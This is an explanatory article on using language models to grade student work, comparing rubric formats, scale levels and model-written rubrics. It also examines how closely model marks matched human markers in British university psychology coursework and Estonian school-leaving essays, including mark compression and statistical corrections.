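The same model can give different marks with the same rubric and reference answer, depending on whether a teacher sends the whole rubric in one request or one line at a time. Marks can also vary with the number of levels allowed for each criterion, such as two or five, and with whether the teacher or a model writes the criteria. On the Java exam that Pathak and colleagues used, a grader that read the rubric one line at a time scored students lower than human markers did, by about a third of the available marks.

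### The whole rubric at once, or one line per call

Pathak and colleagues built one grader that marked the whole rubric in a single call and another that marked one step per call. The second grader received the step, the question, the student's code and the compiler's response, and answered yes or no. Each yes earned the step's marks.

| Compared with the human marks | Whole rubric, OpenAI model | One line per call |
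|---|---|---|
| Average difference, as a share of full marks | +0.082 | −0.329 |
| Average difference, out of 35 marks | +2.9 | −11.5 |
| Correlation | 0.912 | 0.742 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.910 | 0.679 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.882 | 0.378 |

The midpoints of the sample's four mark bands average about 19 out of 35, so an average loss of 11.5 means the line-by-line grader withheld more than half of the marks students had earned. It also ranked the students less well. Its two ICCs differ widely, which Liljequist and colleagues describe as the sign of a severe marker.

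Line-by-line grading was harsher even though its prompt included an instruction to "be liberal" because there was no partial credit, and the whole-rubric prompt had no such instruction. Pathak and colleagues think a model applies a rubric line more strictly when it is given only that line, and gives zero unless the code meets the line in full.

The cricket program suggests how this could happen. The second step in its rubric is to open the specified file, but the student ignored the file name passed to the method and typed a fixed name into the code. The sixth step is to create a new player "using this information", meaning the pieces of text from the fifth step, but the student created an empty player and filled in the details later. The human markers gave both marks, but a grader that saw either step alone would have a reason to answer no. A grader that sees all nine steps can tell that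 the code completes the task. This explanation is only likely, because Pathak and colleagues do not report which steps the line-by-line grader failed.

The whole-rubric grader was also prompted to give a number of marks for each line, so it could give part of a mark when it was uncertain, whereas the line-by-line grader could only answer yes or no.

Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose a program deserves full marks on a rubric of 35 one-mark steps, and the grader wrongly withholds each mark with probability 0.1. The average loss is 35 × 0.1 = 3.5 marks. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the loss is

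$$\sqrt{35 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 1.8 \text{ marks}$$

Only about 1 in 40 such programs would get full marks. Grading each program five times and averaging the totals reduces the spread to 0.8 marks, but programs still lose 3.5 marks on average.

Taking the majority of five verdicts on each step would do better, cutting the average loss to 0.3 marks, but only if the errors were random. A step with a random one-in-ten error would get the same verdict in all five gradings only 59% of the time, whereas the judge in *SWE Atlas* gave five identical verdicts on 99.2% of the criteria. When grading is that consistent, most errors must recur on every run, so neither averaging nor voting can remove them.

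### Does line-by-line grading always lower the marks?

Newer evidence suggests not. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had the same models apply the same criteria both ways. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheaper, faster versions their makers sell. The test covered about 5,000 judgments from nine sets of work that people had already marked. One set has 121 students' chemistry answers, each with a yes-or-no checklist written for its question, and another has 258 of the ELLIPSE essays by English learners. The rest are mostly chatbot replies and dialogues.

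Over all nine sets, giving the models the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The gains for Luna and Gemini came from the learners' essays, where each improved by about 6 points. Without those essays, neither approach was reliably more accurate for any of the three models. On the chemistry answers, which most resemble the Java exam, accuracy changed by about 2 points or less.

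With either method, the models marked the essays lower than the human raters did. Gemini's marks averaged 0.77 of a level below the human marks when it judged one trait at a time and 0.67 below when it judged all six together. Part of the gap arises because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded half marks up when they converted the raters' averages to whole levels.

Two differences from Pathak and colleagues' study could explain why the marks did not collapse. The models are about two years newer, and the instructions are more forgiving. Rao and Callison-Burch used their own grading software. Its standard prompt, given in *Autorubric* (2026), has the model check whether the thing described in a yes-or-no criterion is present, and lets students satisfy a criterion implicitly. Pathak and colleagues asked the model whether the student had correctly implemented the logic of the line. No one seems to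 have tested both wordings on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the difference in marks comes from the wording.

Two ways of applying a rubric can be similarly accurate yet give many different individual marks. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched from grading one rubric line at a time to grading the whole rubric at once, Luna changed 24% of its verdicts, Gemini 12% and DeepSeek 23%. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since repeating an identical whole-rubric request changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts. The rest comes from the method, so a teacher who graded half a class each way would treat the two halves slightly differently.

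The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion spreads to the others. Psychologists have documented it in human raters for a century, and some researchers have found similar effects in models. Luna and Gemini each cost about 1.8 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time, a smaller increase than the number of criteria would suggest. Since the extra calls did not improve accuracy here, putting the whole rubric in one call looks like the better default for student work. A teacher who wants separate calls for another reason should at least include the full rubric as background in each one, though neither study tried this.

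### How many levels should a criterion have?

A model matches human markers less often when the grading scale has more levels. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* using SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions. They prompted Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, with the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines, and did not train it on marked answers.

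SciEntsBank labels every answer in three ways, with two, three or five labels. The two-label version uses correct and incorrect. The five-label version uses correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant and non-domain (for replies such as "I don't know"). The model matched the human label on 76% of answers with two labels (kappa 0.51) and 57% with five (kappa 0.34).

Part of the fall in accuracy is arithmetic, because a lucky match is less likely when there are more labels to choose from. Kappa is

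$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Deng and colleagues' figures imply a chance agreement of about 51% with two labels and 35% with five. If the model had been just as good beyond chance with five labels, so that kappa stayed at 0.51, its accuracy would have been 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.65, or about 68%. The loss of luck therefore accounts for about 8 of the 19 points.

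The other 11 points do not prove that the model judged worse with five labels. With those labels, it got 57 of every 100 answers right and 43 wrong. Four of the five labels count as incorrect in the two-label version, so confusing two of those four is no longer an error once the labels merge. If 19 of the 43 errors were of that kind, merging would raise accuracy from 57% to 76% without any change in the model's judgment.

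Deng and colleagues found that the model's most common mistake was confusing correct answers with partially correct ones, which is still a mistake with two labels. The model also often called irrelevant answers partially correct, which the two-label version does not count as a mistake.

The five labels also don't form a scale. A contradictory answer is wrong in a different way from an irrelevant one, but it doesn't necessarily deserve more or fewer marks. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a teacher changes a criterion from two levels of quality to five.

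For marks, the size of the errors matters more than how often the grader is exactly right. Suppose an answer deserves 2 out of 4 marks on a criterion. A yes-or-no grader has to give 0 or 4, so it is always off by 2 marks. A grader with levels from 0 to 4 might give 2 half the time and 1 or 3 otherwise. It would match the teacher on only 50% of such answers, but its average error would be half a mark. Extra levels help as long as the grader can tell them apart.

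People often can't reliably distinguish five levels of quality. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of open language models, describes an attempt to write five level descriptions for every rubric criterion. For some criteria, the steps were so fine that even experts struggled to score responses accurately, so the developers switched those criteria to yes or no. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, a rater's mark on the ELLIPSE essays matched the rounded average of the other raters' marks only 51% of the time on a five-level scale.

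Models are also less consistent on scales with several levels. In the same study, the three models gave the same verdict both times on about 95% of the yes-or-no chemistry criteria and on 82% to 88% of the five-level essay traits. This comparison is only suggestive, because the subjects differ as well as the number of levels.

### Splitting a criterion instead of adding levels

A teacher can also give partial credit by writing more criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and descriptions of several levels as a middle ground. A checklist becomes less coarse as it gets longer. Ten yes-or-no criteria allow eleven different totals, and the grader never has to choose between "good" and "very good".

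*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives rules for writing rubric lines. Each line should cover one thing, so a line that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first American president and mention his two terms should become two lines. If the original line is worth 2 marks, a student who names Washington but forgets the two terms gets nothing. With two 1-mark lines, the same student gets 1 mark. Splitting a line can therefore make a grader less strict.

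The rules also require each line to contain everything needed to judge it. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" fails because it doesn't name Ottawa. The cricket rubric breaks this rule by referring to "this information". A person reading down the list understands the phrase, so the problem matters most when a grader sees one line at a time. A teacher could fix the line by writing "Creates a player object from the fields of each line, in any order".

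Some criteria are hard to divide into separate checks. A grader can check whether an essay mentions a fact from the source, but "consistent command of the language" has no obvious parts. A teacher could count grammatical errors instead, but a student could then do well by writing only short, safe sentences.

### Can a model write the rubric?

Writing a rubric for every question takes time, which gives teachers a reason to have a model do it. There is little direct evidence on how this affects student work. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024), GPT-4 graded students' science writing with different materials in its prompt. Its grades differed significantly from the instructor's when it had only the instructor's example answer, but not when it also had a rubric, whether the instructor or a model had written the rubric.

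This evidence is encouraging but weak. A statistical test can miss a difference because it includes too few students, and two sets of grades can have the same average while disagreeing about individuals. Every prompt also included the instructor's example answer, so the instructor still supplied much of the content.

Research on model-written code offers more evidence on which model should write the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write rubrics for software faults, but they also tried other models. They used each model's rubrics to score the repairs that the projects' developers had accepted, all of which pass the hidden tests.

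| Model that wrote the rubrics | Faults fixed by the chosen repair | Average rubric score of the accepted human repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 54% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 54% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 54% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | about 45% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | about 43% | 0.67 |

GPT-5 chose a working repair for 50.2% of faults when it had no rubric, so the rubrics from the two Qwen models made its choices worse. Changing the model that applied the rubric mattered much less than changing the model that wrote it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, the judge chose a working repair for 52.6% of faults when it was the small GPT-5-mini and 55.0% when it was GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort. A teacher with a limited budget might use a strong model to write the rubric once and a cheap one to apply it to every student.

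The model that wrote the rubric also affected how repeatable the grading was. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 100 rubric items from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 from Qwen3-32B, each five times on the same repair. The verdict changed at least once for 2% of Claude's items and 9% of Qwen's, though with samples this small, some of the gap could be chance. The team credits the low rates to instructing the models to write atomic, self-contained items.

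Access to the material being graded helped too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could name the relevant class and file in its rubric items when it had the project's code, but without the code it wrote items like one requiring a change to "the kbd role implementation file". Rubrics written without the code led to fewer working repairs, by 4.0 points for one set of attempts and 1.4 for the other. The classroom equivalent would be to give the language model the starter code and a reference solution along with the question.

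### When the model's rubric is too general

*RubricRAG* compared four levels of rubric detail on health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI dataset that includes physicians' rubrics. It tested whether Qwen models scored a physician's answer above a worse one when given no rubric, five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or the physicians' criteria for that particular question.

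The question-specific criteria did best, but even the 37 shared criteria beat having no rubric. The shared criteria often produced ties because the judges marked both answers as meeting them. The task was easy, though, because a model had written the worse answers to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so they were likely to miss the points on a list written for the right question. A teacher more often has to compare two students who both understood the question, but one answered it better.

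The same study scored one set of answers with both the physicians' rubrics and rubrics written by Qwen3-14B. The average score was 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics and −0.035 with the model's.

One printed example suggests a reason for the negative average. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Qwen's rubric has five criteria, worth 17 points in total, that describe what a good answer does. Five more criteria have negative points but also describe good behaviour, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment", worth −2. These total −17, so an answer that does everything right meets all ten criteria and scores zero. A rubric for student work that includes deductions could have the same flaw, which a teacher would quickly catch by scoring a perfect answer by hand.

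Showing the model example rubrics corrected the average score but only partly corrected the ranking of answers. With 20 physician-written rubrics for other health questions, the average score rose to 0.397. With 20 from similar questions, it was 0.408, and the rank correlation between scores from model-written and physician-written rubrics rose from 0.43 with no examples to 0.55, so the two still agreed only moderately on which answers were better. The study used a fairly small model, and a stronger one would probably need less help, but giving it a rubric that the teacher has already written for a similar question takes almost no effort.

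### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* sorts the faults of rubrics into nine types. The researchers, most of them at Snorkel AI, had experts criticise 85 rubrics and revised the list until they found no new types in further rubrics. The examples below come from that paper and from rubrics discussed earlier.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
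|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A term of judgment has no definition | "Somewhat developed" explanations |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has nothing to check a fact against | "Totals are correct", with no totals supplied |
| Non-atomic | One line combines several requirements | Ten marks for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | No line covers something the question requires | No mark for the length check in the anagram problem |
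| Rigid | A line demands more than the question does | Requiring one particular software library |
| Redundant | Two lines reward the same thing | Separate marks for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackable | Padding earns marks | Marks for listing ten advantages, whether or not they are relevant |
| Misaligned | A line tests something else | Requiring academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | Five marks for a file's name and one for the recommendation in it |

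The paper classes the first three faults as problems of reliability and the other six as problems of content validity, which is how well the criteria cover what the question is meant to test. Splitting lines and defining terms fixes the reliability problems, but it doesn't help with a rigid line, which may be clear and still wrong to insist on.

Criteria can give repeatable verdicts and still be too strict. GPT-5 gave the same verdict five times out of five on 98% of the items that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Raghavendra and colleagues. Yet under those rubrics, fixes that human developers had accepted lost 18% of the marks on average. Many of the losses came from items about which part of the code to change. An item that names the exact class is easy to decide, but it fails a developer who fixed the fault somewhere else. Some of the accepted fixes may have had real flaws, so some of the lost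 marks may have been deserved.

Pathak and colleagues' line-by-line grader may have had the same problem. Each step checked a single thing, but a grader that reads "open the specified file" literally could still withhold the mark from the cricket program every time. Grading the program more times would only repeat the strict reading. The remedy is to write down what the teacher would accept, for example "opens the data file for reading; a fixed file name is fine".

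*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies a version of this list to medical tests, separates faults of a single criterion from faults of the whole rubric. A teacher can find a vague or overloaded criterion by reading it alone, but has to compare the whole rubric with the question to notice a missing or duplicated requirement. The paper adds a fault called low signal, in which a rubric gives nearly the same score to answers of very different quality. The broad criteria that produced ties in *RubricRAG* are an example.

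Weights are easy to get wrong even when every criterion is sound. Under the cricket rubric, a program earns 5 out of 9 for creating an empty list, opening the file, skipping the heading, closing the file and returning the list, even if it never reads any player's data.

*The Hitchhikers Guide* examined whether the weights of criteria matched their importance in 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and programming tasks. It could make the comparison in 48 of them, and in 10 of those the less essential criteria tended to carry more marks. GPT-5.5 judged importance by playing five imaginary specialists for each task, so the mismatch is a disagreement between the experts and a model, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

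Having a model check a rubric for faults did not work well either. The paper tested Claude Opus 4.8 on expert rubrics that had each been deliberately given one type of fault, and on the undamaged originals. The model named the right fault, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases. It never identified a rubric that lacked the facts needed for checking, and it recognised only 18% of the originals as sound. Some of the originals may have had real faults, but a teacher who asks a model to review a rubric should expect it to report problems that aren't there and to overlook missing answers.

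## How closely do grades match human marks, and does the match carry over to other classes?

On essays, models usually agree only moderately with human markers, and a good match in one class is weak evidence that they will match in the next. The clearest test comes from three British universities. The same three models, with the same choice of instructions, came fairly close to the markers at one university, but at another they did little better than giving every student the average mark.

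### Sixty-five studies without an average

Li and colleagues recorded a QWK for 38 of the 65 studies they reviewed. The lowest was 0.00, from a study of GPT-4 on a local placement test, and the highest was 0.97. They recorded a correlation for another 22 studies, and these ranged from 0.05 to 0.91.

They did not calculate an average because the studies used different measures, and because some researchers published only the best of dozens of results while others gave the full range. An average would have mixed best cases with typical ones.

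Much of the variation also occurs within single studies. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. A teacher who uses one model and one rubric with one class could therefore get a QWK almost anywhere in the overall range. QWK also falls when the class's marks are close together, as in the earlier example of Grader A.

Li and colleagues observed that agreement tended to be higher on public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. They call this a descriptive pattern, not a tested result, but it suggests that published figures may overstate how closely the models match human marks. Their search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

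### How closely people agree

How good a QWK of 0.6 is depends on how closely two people would agree on the same work, and that varies nearly as much. The raters of the American pupils' retold stories agreed at 0.94 to 0.96, and the markers of the ASAP 2.0 school essays at 0.745. University marking is often less consistent. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of a British psychology degree, in which first and second markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. In a 1990 study, pairs of markers graded university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and their marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.72.

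Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays. On the four English essay sets, two trained markers correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. The best model for each set correlated with one of those markers at 0.51 to 0.69, and on one set its correlation with that marker was higher than the second marker's.

A model can agree with a human marker more closely than two markers agree with each other without being superhuman. Suppose each human mark is the essay's true quality plus a random error, and all markers make errors of the same size. If two markers correlate at $r$, a grader that measured quality perfectly would correlate with either marker at $\sqrt{r}$. For $r$ = 0.47, that is 0.69. Agreement between markers is therefore a useful benchmark, but not an upper limit. Rangel and Davalos cite models trained on marked ASAP 2.0 essays that reached a QWK of 0.78 to 0.80, above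 the 0.745 between markers.

### Three models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues collected 761 pieces of psychology work that staff had already marked for students' degrees. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays, Manchester Metropolitan University 456 pieces of coursework, and Nottingham 172. The work came from 87 assignments and included essays, research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. Students volunteered their work, so the sample may not match the spread of marks in a full year group.

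British universities mark out of 100 and turn the marks into degree classes. A First is 70 or above, an upper second is 60 to 69, a lower second is 50 to 59 and a Third is 40 to 49. In March 2026, the team had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark every assignment without showing them any marked examples. The team used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

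| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| QWK, GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| QWK, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| QWK, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| QWK, best combination of the three | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| Same degree class as the markers, single models | 55–62% | 34–37% | 48–57% |
| RMSE, single models | 7.3–8.2 | 10.6–10.9 | 6.7–7.6 |
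| RMSE if every student got the average mark | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |

RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared error, in marks, so it counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The last row comes from the standard deviation of the human marks, which equals the RMSE of a grader that always gives the average.

GPT-5.4 was the best model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Met, so a university could not have picked the right model from another university's results. At Manchester Met, the models' RMSE was only slightly lower than from giving everyone the same mark. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT-5.4 did worse than giving everyone the same mark, partly because both marked about three points too low. The models still ranked the work somewhat as the human markers did, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.46 at those two universities and up to 0.67 at Cambridge.

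Stronger models have come out since, and Claude Fable 5.1's result on 50 school essays suggests that their grades may be closer to human marks. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison across universities with these newer models.

### What 27 prompts changed

The team tested three options for each of three parts of the prompt. The prompt had no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class with the names of the criteria, or the university's full published criteria. It gave no information about past marks, the share of earlier assignments in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that models tend to bunch marks in the middle. The model either gave a mark directly, considered each criterion first, or chose a degree class and then a mark within it.

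That makes 27 prompts, and each model marked the 153 set-aside assignments with all of them. The table gives the change in average error, in marks out of 100, so a positive number means the marks became less accurate.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric instead of none | +0.06 | +1.26 | +0.02 |
| Share of past work in each degree class | −0.46 | −0.48 | +0.01 |
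| Warning about bunching, added to those shares | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.04 |

The full rubric helped none of the models and made Gemini clearly worse. When Gemini gave a mark directly and knew the distribution of past marks, the full rubric raised its RMSE from 8.72 to 11.78. When it chose a degree class first, the RMSE rose only from 9.28 to 10.07. The reason for this difference is unclear, but making a broad judgment first may limit how literally the model applies the detailed criteria.

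These rubrics weren't written for particular questions, so the result matches the studies of longer rubrics for learners' essays and isn't evidence against lists of steps like the anagram rubric. The models may also have known roughly what first-class work at a British university looks like without being told.

Telling the models how past marks had been distributed made Claude and Gemini more accurate by about half a mark. It did not make GPT-5.4 more accurate, and it lowered its marks by 0.9 on average when they were already too low. The warning about bunching did not help any of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

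The best prompt also differed by university. Gemini did best overall with no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric. Corsi and colleagues ranked the 27 prompts separately for each university and found that the rankings hardly agreed, with correlations from −0.61 to 0.53. Much of this could be chance, since only 27 set-aside assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham had a complete set of marks. A department that tests several prompts on thirty scripts could also end up choosing one that did best by chance.

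### Why First-class work lost twelve marks

The models compressed their marks at all three universities. When markers gave one assignment 10 points more than another, the models gave it only 2.5 to 3 points more on average. The size of the error depended on where the assignment stood. These are the average errors when the three models' marks were combined:

| Human mark | Average machine error |
|---|---|
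| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

An assignment that markers gave 75 would typically get about 63 from the models, which drops it from a First to an upper second. Errors were smallest in the low 60s, where the models' marks centred, so agreement will be better at a university where most students score in the 60s than at one with many Firsts and fails.

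Some of this effect would appear even with a perfect grader. An assignment with a very high mark is more likely than average to have had a generous marker, so a second marker would tend to give it less. If human marks are true quality plus random error, as assumed earlier, a perfect grader would turn a 10-point difference between them into $10r$ points, where $r$ is the correlation between two markers. The study of exam answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72, which would give 4.7 to 7.2 points. The models' differences were well below this, at 2.5 to 3 points, so they do seem to compress marks, although the twelve-mark loss probably overstates how much. Corsi and colleagues had only one agreed mark per assignment, so they could not measure $r$ for their own markers.

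Sunkavalli had two markers for each English essay. Grouping essays by the first marker's mark and then comparing the models with the second marker removes this effect, because the second marker's errors are unrelated to the grouping. Compression remained for all 11 models on two of the four essay sets. It disappeared on the third set and reversed on the fourth, which consists of long narratives. Teachers should therefore check for compression on the essays they are grading before correcting for it.

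### Why combining models did not help

Universities often use a second marker to cancel out the first one's errors, and a panel of models seems to offer the same protection. It works only if the panel's members make different mistakes. If three graders have errors of the same size $s$, and any two graders' errors correlate at $c$, the error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2c}{3}}$$

The three models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so averaging their grades should cut the error by about 3%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The actual cut was similar, with an RMSE over all test assignments of 9.5 to 9.6 for the single models and 9.3 for their average.

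Part of that correlation comes from the human markers. If a marker was too generous with one assignment, all three models will seem too harsh on it. After removing the part of the errors that the human mark predicts, Corsi and colleagues still found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

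Weighting the models by their past accuracy at each university did no better than a plain average. The team concludes that combining models gives nearly the best available accuracy without anyone having to know which model is best.

Rangel and Davalos found the same on school essays. Their best single model had a QWK of 0.604 with the human marks, compared with 0.594 for the median mark of their three best open-weight models and 0.535 for the median of 17 models. They also found that models which agreed more with other models agreed more with people, with a rank correlation of 0.93. At the universities, however, the three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Met, where their marks were furthest from the human marks. Agreement among models may help to identify a weak model, but it does not guarantee that a panel is marking a particular class correctly.

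Debate between models doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system that finds similar essays with known marks and has several models debate the score. On essays that at least one rater had given the lowest or highest possible mark, debate alone helped a little, and most of the improvement came from using the similar essays.

### The same mark every time

Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The models were very consistent from run to run, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.968 for GPT-5.4, 0.998 for Claude and 0.999 for Gemini. Claude gave 98% of assignments the same degree class on all five runs, but its class matched the human markers' 42% of the time.

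Random variation between runs is far too small to account for that disagreement. The rest must come from a stable difference between how the models and the markers judged the work, or from inconsistency among the markers.

### Shifting and stretching the marks

The team fitted two simple corrections on the set-aside assignments and then applied them to the rest. The first adds a constant. Claude marked the set-aside work 3.9 points too low, so the team added 3.9 to all its marks. The second also stretches the marks around their average until they are as spread out as the human marks. For the combined marks, this meant multiplying distances from the average by 1.4 to 2.1.

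| Claude Opus 4.6 | QWK | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| Constant added | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Constant added and marks stretched | 0.491 | 7.58 |

The constant improved both measures. It also cut GPT-5.4's average error by about 0.4 marks but made no reliable difference for Gemini, which had little bias to remove. Stretching raised QWK further but left Claude's average error larger than with no correction.

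The two measures diverge because stretching enlarges the grader's mistakes along with the real differences between students. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the human marks and $r$ the correlation between machine and human marks, and suppose that adding a constant has already removed any bias. Stretching the machine marks to the full human spread gives an average squared error of $2s^2(1-r)$. The smallest average squared error that rescaling can achieve is $s^2(1-r^2)$, which requires the machine marks to have only $r$ times the human spread.

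At $r$ = 0.5, close to Claude's rank correlation of 0.485, the fully stretched marks have a QWK of about 0.50 and an average squared error of $s^2$, the same error as giving every student the average mark. The marks with the smallest error have half the spread of the human marks, an average squared error of $0.75s^2$, and a QWK of 0.40. A department that chose its correction by QWK alone would pick the stretched marks, despite their larger errors.

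A grader that can't tell good work from bad very well makes smaller errors on average by staying near the middle. Uncertainty should therefore compress the marks somewhat, and rescaling can't remove this compression without a better ranking of the assignments. Stretching the marks may still be worthwhile for finding possible Firsts and fails for a person to check, but it is a poor way to set final marks.

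### Why one university was harder than another

The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues calculated what the gap would be if both universities had the same mix of degree classes, and it was still 2.7 marks, because the models made larger errors at Manchester Met on work of the same class. For assignments in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The other 0.4 marks of the gap came from the mix of classes, as Manchester Met's marks were more spread out, with 64% of them outside the 60s.

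The type of assignment didn't explain it. Within Manchester Met, the average size of the error was similar for essays, reports, case studies and reflective pieces. But the combined models marked research reports 6.0 points too low on average and coursework essays only 1.4 too low, so adding a constant that corrected the essay marks would still leave the report marks 4.6 points too low.

The human markers may explain part of the difference. If Manchester Met's markers were less consistent than Cambridge's, every grader would look worse there, but there is no way to check this with only one mark per assignment. Double-marking even a sample at each university would help show whether low agreement comes from a weak grader or from inconsistent human marks.

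To see what the models might be rewarding, Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity, and spelling mistakes. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the combined machine marks with 20. A statistical model that used the features and the university explained 38.5% of the variation in the machine marks but only 11.1% in the human marks.

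Averaging makes the machine marks easier to predict, but the features also explained 32% to 36.5% of the variation in single models' marks, far more than in human marks. Inconsistent human marking can't explain the whole gap, because even if half the variation in human marks were random, the features would explain only about 22% of the rest.

The models and the markers both gave higher marks to longer, denser assignments with richer vocabulary, but only the models gave higher marks to assignments with complex, harder-to-read sentences. A student who makes a good argument in plain prose could therefore get a lower mark from a model than a student who makes a similar argument in longer sentences. These are correlations, though, and the features may go together with other qualities that affected the models' marks.

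On school essays, by contrast, Rangel and Davalos found that human marks correlated with length at 0.73, and the typical model's marks at only 0.42. On a scale of 1 to 6, the models marked the shortest fifth of essays about half a mark too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 of a mark too low. Agreement with the human markers also varied by essay question, from a typical QWK of 0.38 on driverless cars to 0.58 on car-free cities. It tended to be highest on questions where the human marks depended least on length.

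### Two national exams in Estonia

In Estonia, two people mark each upper secondary school-leaving essay without seeing the other's mark. If they differ by more than 30%, a third person marks it. That happened to 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Only 165 students appealed in those two years, and more than half of them got a higher mark.

The country is moving these exams onto computers, which makes machine marking possible. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested five models on trial exams from 2024, with 781 essays from grade 9 and 764 from grade 12. The pupils wrote in Estonian, in an exam for native speakers. The rubric has nine criteria worth 0 to 3 each, for a total of 27, and the models marked one criterion per call. Two models marked both grades with the standard instructions:

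| | Bias, grade 9 | Bias, grade 12 | Average error, grade 9 | Average error, grade 12 | Within the human range, grade 9 | Within the human range, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | +1.73 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 61% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | +4.68 | 2.94 | 4.97 | 64% | 36% |

The errors are in marks out of 27. To set the human range, the researchers added up the lower of the two markers' scores on every criterion, then did the same with the higher ones. This range is generous because it is wider than the gap between the two markers' totals. Across all the models, 36% to 68% of essays received scores within it. Karjus and colleagues write in their conclusion that the models' scores were "always staying within the human score range", but these figures contradict that.

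The change in bias between grades matters more for a school. Gemini marked the younger pupils too harshly and the older ones too generously. If an exam board had checked Gemini on grade 9 and added 1.11 to every mark, the bias in the grade 12 marks would have risen from 1.73 to 2.84.

This seems to be because both models marked on something closer to a fixed scale, without raising their standard for the older pupils as much as the human markers did. The markers gave the older pupils 13.9 on average, against 16.1 for the younger ones, because the grade 12 exam has a higher standard. Both models gave the older pupils slightly higher marks than the younger ones. Stronger instructions not to be lenient reduced GPT-4.1's bias in grade 12 only from 4.68 to 4.27. All five models are now old, and a current model might adjust its standard better, but a school would have to check each year group to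 find out.

### Classes of English learners

No study from 2026 appears to have tested models on second-language learners' essays at several institutions, as Corsi and colleagues did for psychology. Nearly half of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed involved people writing in a second language, so the gap is in research design rather than interest.

The compression found in the psychology results probably applies to learners too, because it appears in school, university and TOEFL essays alike. It is harder to judge whether the weight that models put on sentence complexity would also be a problem. Sentence complexity is mostly a distraction in a psychology assignment, but a test of English is supposed to measure control of complex sentences, so the same weighting could make a model's marks better. Raters of international tests are also trained on a single scale, so their marks may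 be more consistent than those of three separate psychology departments.

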